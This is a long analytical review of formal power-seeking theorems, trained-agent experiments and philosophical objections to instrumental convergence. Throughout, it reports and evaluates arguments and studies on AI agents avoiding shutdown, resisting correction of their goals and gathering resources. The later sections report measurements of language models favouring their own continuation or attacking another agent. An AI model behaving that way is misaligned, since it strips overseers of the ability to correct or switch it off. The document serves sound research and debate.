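Turner and colleagues call each row a *visit distribution*. The row is enough to score the plan, because the return is the time in each place multiplied by the reward there, added across the row. Swapping the columns for the west and east rooms turns the row for going west into the row for going east and staying. In this sense, the options behind the east door *contain a copy* of the options behind the west door, and they also include the back room.

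If going west is strictly best under some reward function *R*, the west room must have a higher reward than the east room, since otherwise going east and staying would do at least as well. Swapping the rewards of those two rooms gives a new reward function, *R*′. Under *R*′, going east and staying earns what going west earned under *R*, and going west earns the smaller amount that going east and staying earned under *R*. Going east is therefore strictly best under *R*′.

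So every reward function that favours west has a partner in the same orbit that favours east. No two west-favouring functions share a partner, because repeating the swap recovers the original function. Therefore, at least as many members of every orbit favour east as favour west. The proof works without calculating what the robot would do under any particular reward function, so it applies even to environments far too large to solve.

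The back room can make east the better choice in most orderings of the rewards, rather than in only half. If the hallway's reward stays fixed, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. West is best in the two cases where the west room has the 10, and east is best in three others. The remaining case has 5 in the west room, 0 in the east room and 10 in the back room. Going east then means earning nothing for one step before reaching the 10, which is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2. East is therefore best in four of the six cases if γ is above 1/2, and in three if γ is below 1/2. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, east is best in four cases whenever γ is above 0.1.

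For the general result, let F(*s*, *a*) be the set of visit distributions available to an agent that takes action *a* in state *s*. Suppose that F(*s*, *a*) contains a copy of F(*s*, *a*′), where the copying works by swapping pairs of states. Suppose also that the agent can get to the states beyond either action only by taking one of those actions in *s*. Then for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

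$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(a\text{ is optimal in }s)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(a'\text{ is optimal in }s).$$

If *a*′ never leads back to *s*, then *a* also seeks more POWER than *a*′ for most distributions. If *a* allows a plan outside the copy, such as the back room, that is uniquely best for some reward function, then the reverse inequalities fail whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

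Turner and colleagues suggest applying this result to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase rules out every future in which it is intact, whereas a robot that leaves it alone can still break it later. They therefore expect optimal policies to tend to avoid breaking it straight away.

### Agents that care only about the long run

Exact copies are rare outside small examples. If a corridor of 50 squares separates the east door from the two rooms behind it, the swap no longer works, because the robot settles in the west room after one step but needs 51 to settle in an east room. With γ = 0.9, the corridor multiplies the value of everything beyond it by 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent, so the robot might well go west even if both east rooms were better.

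To get around this, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their *average reward* over an unlimited run, which corresponds to letting γ go to 1. A corridor of any finite length makes no difference to such an agent, because its average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. These shares together are called a *recurrent state distribution*. If the robot settles in one room, that room has a share of 1. If it shuttles between two rooms for ever, each has a share of 1/2.

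Their main theorem, number 6.13 in the paper, compares two sets of these long-run patterns, both open to the agent from its present state *s*. Call the sets *A* and *B*, and suppose that *B* contains a copy of *A*. Suppose also that the patterns in *A* and *B* have no states in common with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{some pattern in }B\text{ is best on average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{some pattern in }A\text{ is best on average}).$$

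The proof uses the same swap as before. The condition about shared states ensures that swapping rewards between *A* and *B* leaves the value of every rival pattern unchanged. Without it, the swap might make some third pattern best, and the pairing would fail.

In the hallway, *A* contains one pattern, settling in the west room, and *B* contains two, settling in the east room and settling in the back room. Three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways, of which four favour going east and two favour going west, however long the corridor is.

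The theorem has a corollary that concerns shutdown. Let *x* be a state in which the agent can settle permanently, and suppose that there is at least one other such state it can be sure of reaching. Then for most distributions it is at least as likely that some pattern other than settling in *x* is best as that settling in *x* is best:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{some pattern other than }x\text{ is best})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(x\text{ is best}).$$

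If there is a third such state, the reverse does not hold. Swapping the reward of *x* with that of one of the alternatives proves this.

This applies to any state where the agent can settle. For example, a robot can stand in the middle of a room for ever, and the corollary implies that most reward functions don't make that spot the best place to stay. The robot might still cross the spot many times. But designers often represent shutdown as a *terminal* state, which the agent can never leave, so an agent that does best by ending up somewhere else has to avoid entering it at all. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

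"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this with the full game of Pac-Man, in a position where going left means immediate death by a ghost and the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score. However, the result covers only immediate death, and an optimal policy may still have Pac-Man die later. The "game over" screen shows the maze as it was when Pac-Man died, so dying elsewhere, with other pellets eaten, is a different end state and counts as one of the alternatives.

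The theorem also guarantees only that at least as many members of each orbit favour survival as favour death, however many alternatives there are. Turner and colleagues asked whether many swaps would guarantee a larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli proved that they would, as part of a generalisation to agents that are not optimal. If *n* different swaps each turn a preference for death into a preference for survival, and no two of them ever produce the same result, then at least *n* times as many members of each orbit favour survival as favour death. In the Pac-Man table *n* is 2, which gives the four-to-two majority.

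### Where the theorems stop

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Several of the limits they give come from the mathematical setting. The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must see the whole state at every step, which a robot in a building rarely can. The average-reward theorem holds at γ = 1. POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the same result for the probability that an action is optimal to later work.

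The symmetry conditions are also strict. If the hallway's east door jams one time in ten and the west door never does, the options to the east no longer contain an exact copy of the options to the west. The result on keeping options open then does not apply, even though the robot's situation has barely changed. Turner and colleagues hoped for a version that would cover almost similar sets of options. They expect many environments to come close to meeting the conditions because space is regular. For example, a building with three similar rooms offers three similar sets of places to settle.

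The theorems also assume an agent that always finds the best policy, and so does the definition of POWER. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by that definition you have the power to win, even though you don't know which ticket to buy. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one branch leads to two end states that are easy to find and the other leads to three, two of which require picking out a single action from an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and a perfectly patient agent, POWER is 2/3 on the first branch and 3/4 on the second. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will in practice find only one of the three end states, so the first branch offers it more options. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy in the definition with the best policy the agent knows how to find, but they prove their main theorems only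 for optimal policies.

Even optimal agents do not tend to seek POWER in every environment. Turner and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the action that seeks more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The same figures arise in a layout where a robot can go north to room A or directly to a landing. From A it can stay or continue to the landing, and from the landing it can settle in room B or room C. For a perfectly patient robot with uniform rewards, room A has a POWER of 3/4, because the robot can still reach all three rooms from there, and the landing has a POWER of 2/3. But if B or C is the best room, going through A means spending a step in a worse one, and that loss matters however close γ gets to 1. Going north is therefore optimal only if A is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

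This does not contradict the average-reward theorem, which describes where an agent tends to end up rather than which actions it takes to get there. The theorem does imply that an agent tends to choose one branch of a fork over the other if that branch contains a copy of the other's long-run patterns and each choice permanently rules out what lies beyond the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. Shutdown fits this description well if nobody will switch the machine back on.

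The most important limit on using the theorem to predict how real machines will behave is that its definition of "most" counts every reward function in an orbit equally. Designers try to choose good reward functions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to write some than others. If shutdown is one of 1,000 end states, each with a different reward, it is best under only one in a thousand arrangements of those rewards, but a designer who wants shutdown to be best can give it the highest reward. The theorem therefore puts no limit on how often designers choose from the minority of reward functions that don't favour keeping options open.

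Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their model partly supports this. If shutdown has the highest reward, an agent that maximises average reward will end up switched off, but a finite delay doesn't lower its average reward, so the reward function doesn't determine when it shuts down. If the agent can settle anywhere with a higher reward, it will avoid shutdown. In both cases, a fixed reward for shutdown gives the agent no reason to keep working until somebody wants it to stop, and then stop. This difficulty comes from the form of the reward function and doesn't depend on how many reward functions encourage power-seeking.

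Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drew a stronger conclusion from the theorems, arguing that an intelligent agent would "very probably" resist correction because most possible goals conflict with human ones. This follows only if an actual agent's goal is something like a random draw from an orbit, which the theorems do not show. Philosophers have since disputed how much such theorems imply about real agents, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* singles this one out as among the most detailed.

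The theorems concern a single agent and do not cover effects on anyone else in the environment, so they do not show that keeping options open involves taking things from other people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. John Wentworth, in a review posted under *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, traced the problem to the model. A state in a plain Markov decision process has no internal parts, so it is hard even to express the idea that two agents compete for the same fuel, or that an agent controls one part of the world and not another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had avoided this problem by building regions and resources into their model.

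In May 2023 Turner added a note at the top of the blog post, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner now thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, because it treated the reward function as the trained agent's goal.

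## From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner had already argued the point behind that note in an essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A trained agent may fall short of the best policy for its reward function, or it may pursue something other than reward, and the theorems about optimal policies don't cover either case.

### What reward does to a policy

The essay is about algorithms like PPO, and its main example is a robot learning to put rubbish in a bin, with a person pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever parts of the robot's network recognise rubbish and steer the arm towards the bin, which makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Even if the robot later works out that pressing the button itself would also change its network, Turner sees no reason why it would do so. Its choices depend on what training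 has strengthened so far, which concerns rubbish rather than buttons.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Selecting for high reward in training doesn't necessarily produce such agents, because it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training equally favours pursuing reward, the object and red things. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

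Some algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy, which looks like a stronger objection. Turner replies that the proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner does not rule out reward optimisers. A robot that happened to hit the button early on, while acting more or less at random, would become more likely to hit it again. An agent that plans explicitly for reward is a reward optimiser by design, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy without planning through a model of the world. The essay also compares expecting a robot to pursue reward with expecting one trained in a blue room to pursue blue walls, implying that both are far-fetched. The second is more plausible than it sounds, because agents do sometimes pursue something that merely coincided with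 reward during training, such as the corner where the coin always lay. This supports the general point that the reward function does not determine the agent's goal.

The argument doesn't reject instrumental convergence, and in fact relies on it. Like the chess robot that would resist a taste for checkers, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin has reason not to turn itself into one that wants the button pressed. Turner expects the same of most goals an agent might acquire. (Quintin Pope, whom the essay quotes, adds that such a robot might take control of the button anyway, to stop other people from changing its goals.)

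The consequences are more serious for the theorem about average reward, because it describes what is optimal under a reward function, which need not be what the trained agent pursues. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained agents have. The theorem still holds for an agent that plans perfectly towards its own goal, if we take the "reward function" to describe that goal. But predicting anything from this requires knowing which goals training tends to produce.

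### Decisions that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli get round part of this problem by asking less about the agent. They consider any procedure that takes in a parameter θ and makes a choice. Let *f*(*A* | θ) be the probability that it chooses something in the set *A*, and *f*(*B* | θ) the same for *B*. The procedure is *retargetable* from *A* to *B* if there is a permutation φ of the parameter's entries that reverses every preference for *A*:

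$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

The parameter θ may be a utility function, as in the Pac-Man table, or the reward function that designers use in a training run. In the second case, *f*(*A* | θ) is the probability that the run produces an agent that brings about *A*. That agent need not pursue θ or any other goal.

Their result about *n* swaps, which gave Pac-Man its four-to-two majority, holds for any procedure with *n* distinct permutations of this kind, provided that the model allows all the permuted parameters. In every orbit

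$$\big|\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\big|\;\ge\;n\,\big|\{\theta': f(A\mid\theta')>f(B\mid\theta')\}\big|.$$

The proof pairs settings as before, except that each one favouring *A* now has *n* partners favouring *B*.

The first move in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a simple example. The player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Let *A* contain only "down" and *B* the other four moves. Suppose a procedure picks the move with the highest reward. Five different rewards can be assigned to the moves in 120 ways, and the procedure picks "down" in 24 of them and one of the other moves in 96. The four permutations swap the reward for "down" with the reward for each of the other moves in turn.

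The procedure need not be optimal to get this four-to-one majority. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for a simple learner that tries moves for a limited number of rounds, usually repeating the best one so far, and then settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. It may miss the best move because it never tried it. A procedure that ignores θ and picks at random also qualifies, since it chooses one of the four other moves with probability 4/5 under every setting. A retargetable procedure can therefore tend to do something without trying to do it.

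The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always goes down, because no permutation changes its choice. The theorem's conclusion is also false for such a procedure, since every setting leads to the smaller set.

It also matters what the parameter assigns values to. Suppose that every first move except "down" kills the explorer. Under most settings, a procedure that scores moves still selects a fatal one, while a procedure that scores outcomes selects "down", because staying alive leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, and also less useful, than retargetability over outcomes.

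For longer stretches of play, they compare staying in the first room with leaving it. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the explorer leaves, because it can be in other rooms and have more combinations of points and items. If the procedure maximises the reward for the final screen, *n* is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

A trained agent has to discover those screens first. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards the designers attach to the items. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if this algorithm trains an agent that stays behind with the key, the key must carry more reward than the sword, so swapping the two rewards would send the agent to get the sword. They speculate that better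 algorithms are generally more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful largely because people can direct it to different tasks.

This argument about what such algorithms would do is plausible, but Turner and Tadepalli did not test it by training agents under many permuted rewards. The earlier objection that designers do not choose settings at random also applies.

### Goals that fit the training

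Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take the designers' choice into account by counting only goals consistent with what the agent did in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal that can be written as a reward function, which may differ from the one the designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was optimal in each state it visited during training. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end.

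Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a state it never visited in training, where one action is certain to shut it down. The agent never visited the shutdown state in training either. The rewards of unvisited states did not affect the agent's behaviour in training, so Krakovna and Kramar can permute them in any way and the resulting reward function will still be in the set.

Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown as a state that pays its reward once. The agent could instead go to another state *x* and keep returning to it. Let *v* be the number of visits it expects to make to *x*, with later visits counting for less. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least *v* times the reward of *x*. If *v* is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards makes shutdown the worse choice. With *n* such states there are *n* distinct swaps, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least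 *n* times as many compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. Krakovna and Kramar express this as a share of *n*/(*n* + 1).

The discount rate determines how many states count. Take a robot in the middle of an empty ten-by-ten floor that can stand still on any square. A square it can reach in *k* steps has

$$v=\frac{\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.5, this is greater than 1 only for the robot's own square and the four next to it, so *n* is 5 and the share is at least 5/6. With γ = 0.9, it is greater than 1 for squares up to 22 steps away, which covers the whole floor, so *n* is 100 and the share is at least 99 per cent.

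These figures depend on several assumptions about the rewards and the new situation. One is that rewards can't be negative. If every state had a reward of −1, the robot would receive −1 once for shutting down and −1 at every step for carrying on, so its best choice would be to shut down at once. Another is that shutdown gives its reward only once. If it gave the reward at every step, as a dead end does in the model of Turner and colleagues, then with γ below 1 the swap would be certain to work only for squares one step away.

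Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any training state. The permutation step seems to need the reverse condition too, that the agent can't get from a training state to the new situation, but they don't list it. If the agent could get from a training state to an unvisited one, moving a large reward there might make the detour optimal, and the new reward function would no longer fit the agent's behaviour in training. The robot with the coin meets both conditions because it can't move the coin.

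The assumption I would trust least when applying the result to real agents is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set.

 

Nearly all the functions in that set assign unrelated values to the unvisited states, whereas a neural network trained on images tends to respond similarly to similar images. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in CoinRun headed for the end of the level, which is a recognisable goal. An agent with that goal may still have reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't reach the end of the level once it is off. But this is the same argument as for the coffee robot, which starts from a single goal, and counting functions does not strengthen it.

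### POWER in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two agents in a small maze. Their agents follow optimal policies, so the experiments don't test whether trained networks behave this way, but they do show how the planning horizon and the presence of another agent affect which positions are instrumentally valuable. For a single agent with a discount rate of 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, where several squares are one step away. For a far-sighted agent, it is concentrated near the centre of the maze.

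The maze has 31 squares, and the two agents stand for a human and a much faster-learning machine. Each agent has its own reward for every pair of positions, which the experimenters draw independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The human learns an optimal policy while the machine moves at random. The human's policy then stays fixed, and the machine learns the best response to it. Harris and simonsdsuo repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, average the results to get each agent's POWER in every joint position, and calculate the correlation between the two:

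| Discount rate | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. Forbidding the agents to share a square has opposite effects at the two horizons. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand next to each other, so they have a common interest in keeping apart. With γ = 0.99, the machine's POWER is highest where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appears fairly abruptly as γ rises above about 0.9.

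"Unrelated goals" has a special meaning here, because each agent's reward depends on where the other is standing. If each agent cared only about its own square and they could share squares, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The machine also has the advantage of responding to a human who can't adapt. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs rather than a systematic study.

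### Hiders that lock away the ramps

The best-known example in learned behaviour is a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, every hider gets a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents get no reward for touching objects. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers can't move and neither team gets any reward.

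At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

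Here trained agents take control of objects, and deny them to opponents, only because this helps them earn reward later. The two teams have opposite goals, yet both learn to use boxes and ramps, which is a modest form of convergence. But two opposed goals in one game are not "a wide range of final goals". A more direct test would train agents on many different rewards in the same environment and count how many of them lock objects.

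The game also doesn't show that the hiders work out why locking helps. Locking increased their reward in millions of games, so PPO could have strengthened it as a habit. Such a habit can persist after it stops being useful. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The coffee robot, by contrast, is supposed to disable its switch without practice, because it predicts what the switch will do.

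Power can also become concentrated among cooperating agents. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training a team only on its shared task can leave one agent able to ruin the result for everybody, by failing or by acting maliciously. They propose penalising such concentration during training.

### Recent measurements

Most recent work on self-preservation tests language models, and there seem to be few measurements from 2025 and 2026 on agents without language. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, gave 15 models decisions that affected the models themselves, such as whether to hand their work to a replacement. The models put their own continuation or permissions ahead of what the user needed in 26.4 per cent of episodes, and rates for individual models ranged from 4 to 64 per cent.

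These results are hard to apply to the agents in the theorems. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials when energy was running out, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in either case. Language models are also trained on a great deal of human writing about survival and may be imitating it. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies of self-preservation, both on language models, and rated their evidence as weakly positive. Neither study tested whether models acquire resources or take precautions well in advance, and the review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions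 to how the scenarios are set up.

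## Whether useful means will be pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together. Two of them are the halves of Bostrom's thesis: *Goal Realization*, that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals, and *Goal Pursuit*, that many agents are likely to pursue them. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument that power-seeking machines threaten humanity needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but its defenders usually start from Goal Realization. (Even that claim needs some care. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.)

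Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest. Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and the money isn't worth that much damage to them. Most people want a salary, few would commit a robbery, and very few try to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, since they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

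Pursuing something also has drawbacks that having it does not. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would be useful, but Gallow isn't likely to try, because the attempt would take up valuable time and might well fail. Some people have replied that the drawbacks of pursuing such things would be small for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer seems only partly right. Greater skill reduces the time and energy a project takes, whatever the agent's goal, but it doesn't remove an agent's objection to the project itself.

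A defender of the thesis can reply that both examples rely on a person with many competing values. Fairness is not among the coffee robot's goals, and the robot has no better use for its time. Whether real machines will resemble the robot or the philosopher depends on their goals, which the usefulness of power does not determine.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not close this gap, because they concern agents that avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would matter if an agent already had a goal that threatened humanity, since people could not simply switch it off, but it gives no reason to expect such a goal. Nor does POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals. An agent might seek POWER to save the whales. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.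 But an agent can value its options without causing a catastrophe to protect them, and it might even have fewer options in a world without people to interact with.

The best reply is that a machine could disempower people without having any goal that concerns them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent takes resources from a region because it is indifferent to what happens there. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that designers could give the region where people live a large weight, so that the agent would send resources there instead. That answers the case of indifference, but in the universe made of bits the agent rearranged a region it cared about to suit its own preferences. Designers would therefore also have to make the agent care about the right things in the region where people live.

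A second objection is that a simple change to the environment can reverse the theorems' conclusion. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Suppose an agent that cares only about where it ends up can settle in shutdown or in any of nine rooms, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in a tenth of the possible arrangements of rewards among the states. If 81 Dreamland states replace shutdown, the best state is in Dreamland in nine tenths of the arrangements. The same counting argument then implies that most agents will enter Dreamland.

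Thorstad sees two ways to respond. If we accept the prediction, designers can remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. If we reject it because any sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then the number of states is not good evidence about what agents will do.

It seems better to reject the prediction and stop relying on the count of reward functions. A robot that wants to deliver coffee will avoid Dreamland, as it avoids shutdown, because there is no coffee to deliver in any of the 81 states. The objection therefore leaves the argument from a particular goal intact, but it does show that the proportion of reward functions favouring shutdown depends heavily on how finely someone divides the world into states.

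Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations of an agent's values don't influence its motives. An agent acts on the values it has, and a permutation of them matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with it. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doubts that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour a crime, but hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

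In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Ben Garfinkel that supports this objection. Most ways of arranging car parts don't produce a working car, but that is no reason to expect the next car off the production line to fail. Similarly, if designers can select effectively among motivational systems, it matters much less what most of those systems are like. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether they can.

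Defenders' strongest answer is Krakovna and Kramar's result about states an agent never visited in training. Thorstad's upbringing presumably covered robbery, whereas an agent's training may not have covered anything like the situation in which it could seize power. But Thorstad's doubt about the swapped values still applies to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those consistent with its training.

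The 2024 paper also criticises the kind of agent in these models, which is supposedly wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. Defenders can reply that the orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent. Thorstad accepts that such an agent is possible but wants an argument that real machines will be so badly motivated.

### An agent with random desires

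Gallow asks how much one can predict about an imaginary superintelligence, called Sia, while knowing almost nothing about its desires. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires.

A *world*, in this model, is a complete way that things might turn out. Sia's desires give each world *W* a number, *D*(*W*), and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

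$$EU(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W),$$

where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of *W* if Sia performs act *A*. Sampling the desires randomly means that every world has the same expected value, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that the value of one world carries no information about the value of another. Gallow also assumes that no two acts can lead to exactly the same world, because a world includes what Sia did. This allows for a Sia that would rather carry on calculating the digits of pi than take a break to disempower humanity.

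Under these assumptions, for any two acts *A* and *B*, Sia is as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as *B* to *A*, because the difference between their expected utilities is a sum of independent quantities, each as likely to be positive as negative. With *n* acts available, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. With three acts, for example, the chance is at least a quarter.

Some acts are nevertheless more likely than others to be the best of three or more. If the values of the worlds follow the same normal distribution, Sia tends to favour acts with more predictable results. Averaging over many possible worlds moves an act's expected utility towards the middle, which makes the act less likely to be either best or worst. If one act leads to a single world for certain, a second is an even gamble between two worlds, and a third is an even gamble among four, their probabilities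 of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent respectively.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and could first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose the better of *a* and *b* with those desires intact. If it changes them, it gets only *a* with the new desires. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three.

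The other tendency is to favour choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for ten days. If the only possible outcomes are getting one of the ten prizes, today's is the best with probability 1/10, so Sia waits with probability 9/10.

Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking, and argues that the three tendencies give at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe. They raise the probability of certain acts without making those acts likely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will choose either. It is also unclear whether the tendencies favour or discourage the acts that people fear. Wiping out humanity might lead to a more predictable future, but how an attempt would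 go depends on how people respond, which is hard to predict. If Sia improved its own mind, it might find its later choices harder to foresee. People may threaten to change Sia's desires, but they may also help to satisfy them.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that preferring more choices differs from preferring survival. If Sia takes the safe option, it survives and the game ends. If it plays, it has a one-in-six chance of dying, and each time it survives it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. This depends on the safe option leaving Sia with no further choices. If the safe option left Sia with as many later choices as surviving a round does, the same tendency would favour safety.

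Defenders can make a similar reply about resources. Even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, it can be more likely to choose one first move than another. In the game with ten prizes, the two plans in any pair are equally likely to be preferred, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. If gathering resources makes many more plans possible, many random agents will start by gathering them. Gallow's third tendency already allows for this, so the disagreement is about how often resources make more choices available in practice, and whether this outweighs the preference for predictable results.

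Another weakness is the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. A Sia that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other to enjoy one with 1,001. Real goals are usually more orderly, and if more paperclips are always better, extra wire and energy are useful. But a defender who appeals to orderly goals is assuming something about the agent's desires. Thorstad likewise concludes from Gallow's results that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires substantive assumptions about the agents and what motivates them.

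*The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about persistence, without using a probability distribution over goals, and so avoids the dispute about random desires. But it concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### When options can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to state precisely what is right about the thesis. He uses decision trees, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each outcome. At any point in the tree, the agent's remaining strategies determine the set of lotteries available to it. The larger this set, the more power the agent has. The agent chooses the branch that contains the lottery it most prefers.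 Unlike the earlier theorems, this framework doesn't require rewards at every step or a world divided into regions.

Tarsney's random agent has utilities between 0 and 1. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value every outcome equally. Given a choice between two branches, a relation such as "more powerful than" is *weakly* convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the branch it ranks higher, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney proves the following results:

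| What the more powerful branch offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other branch, and more | Strict |
| The same, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other branch with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | Strict |

Survival roughly fits the top row. An agent that stays on could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were switched off, and it may be able to do better. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. General-purpose resources such as money or energy come closer to the second row, if they make an agent better at achieving its goal, whatever that goal is.

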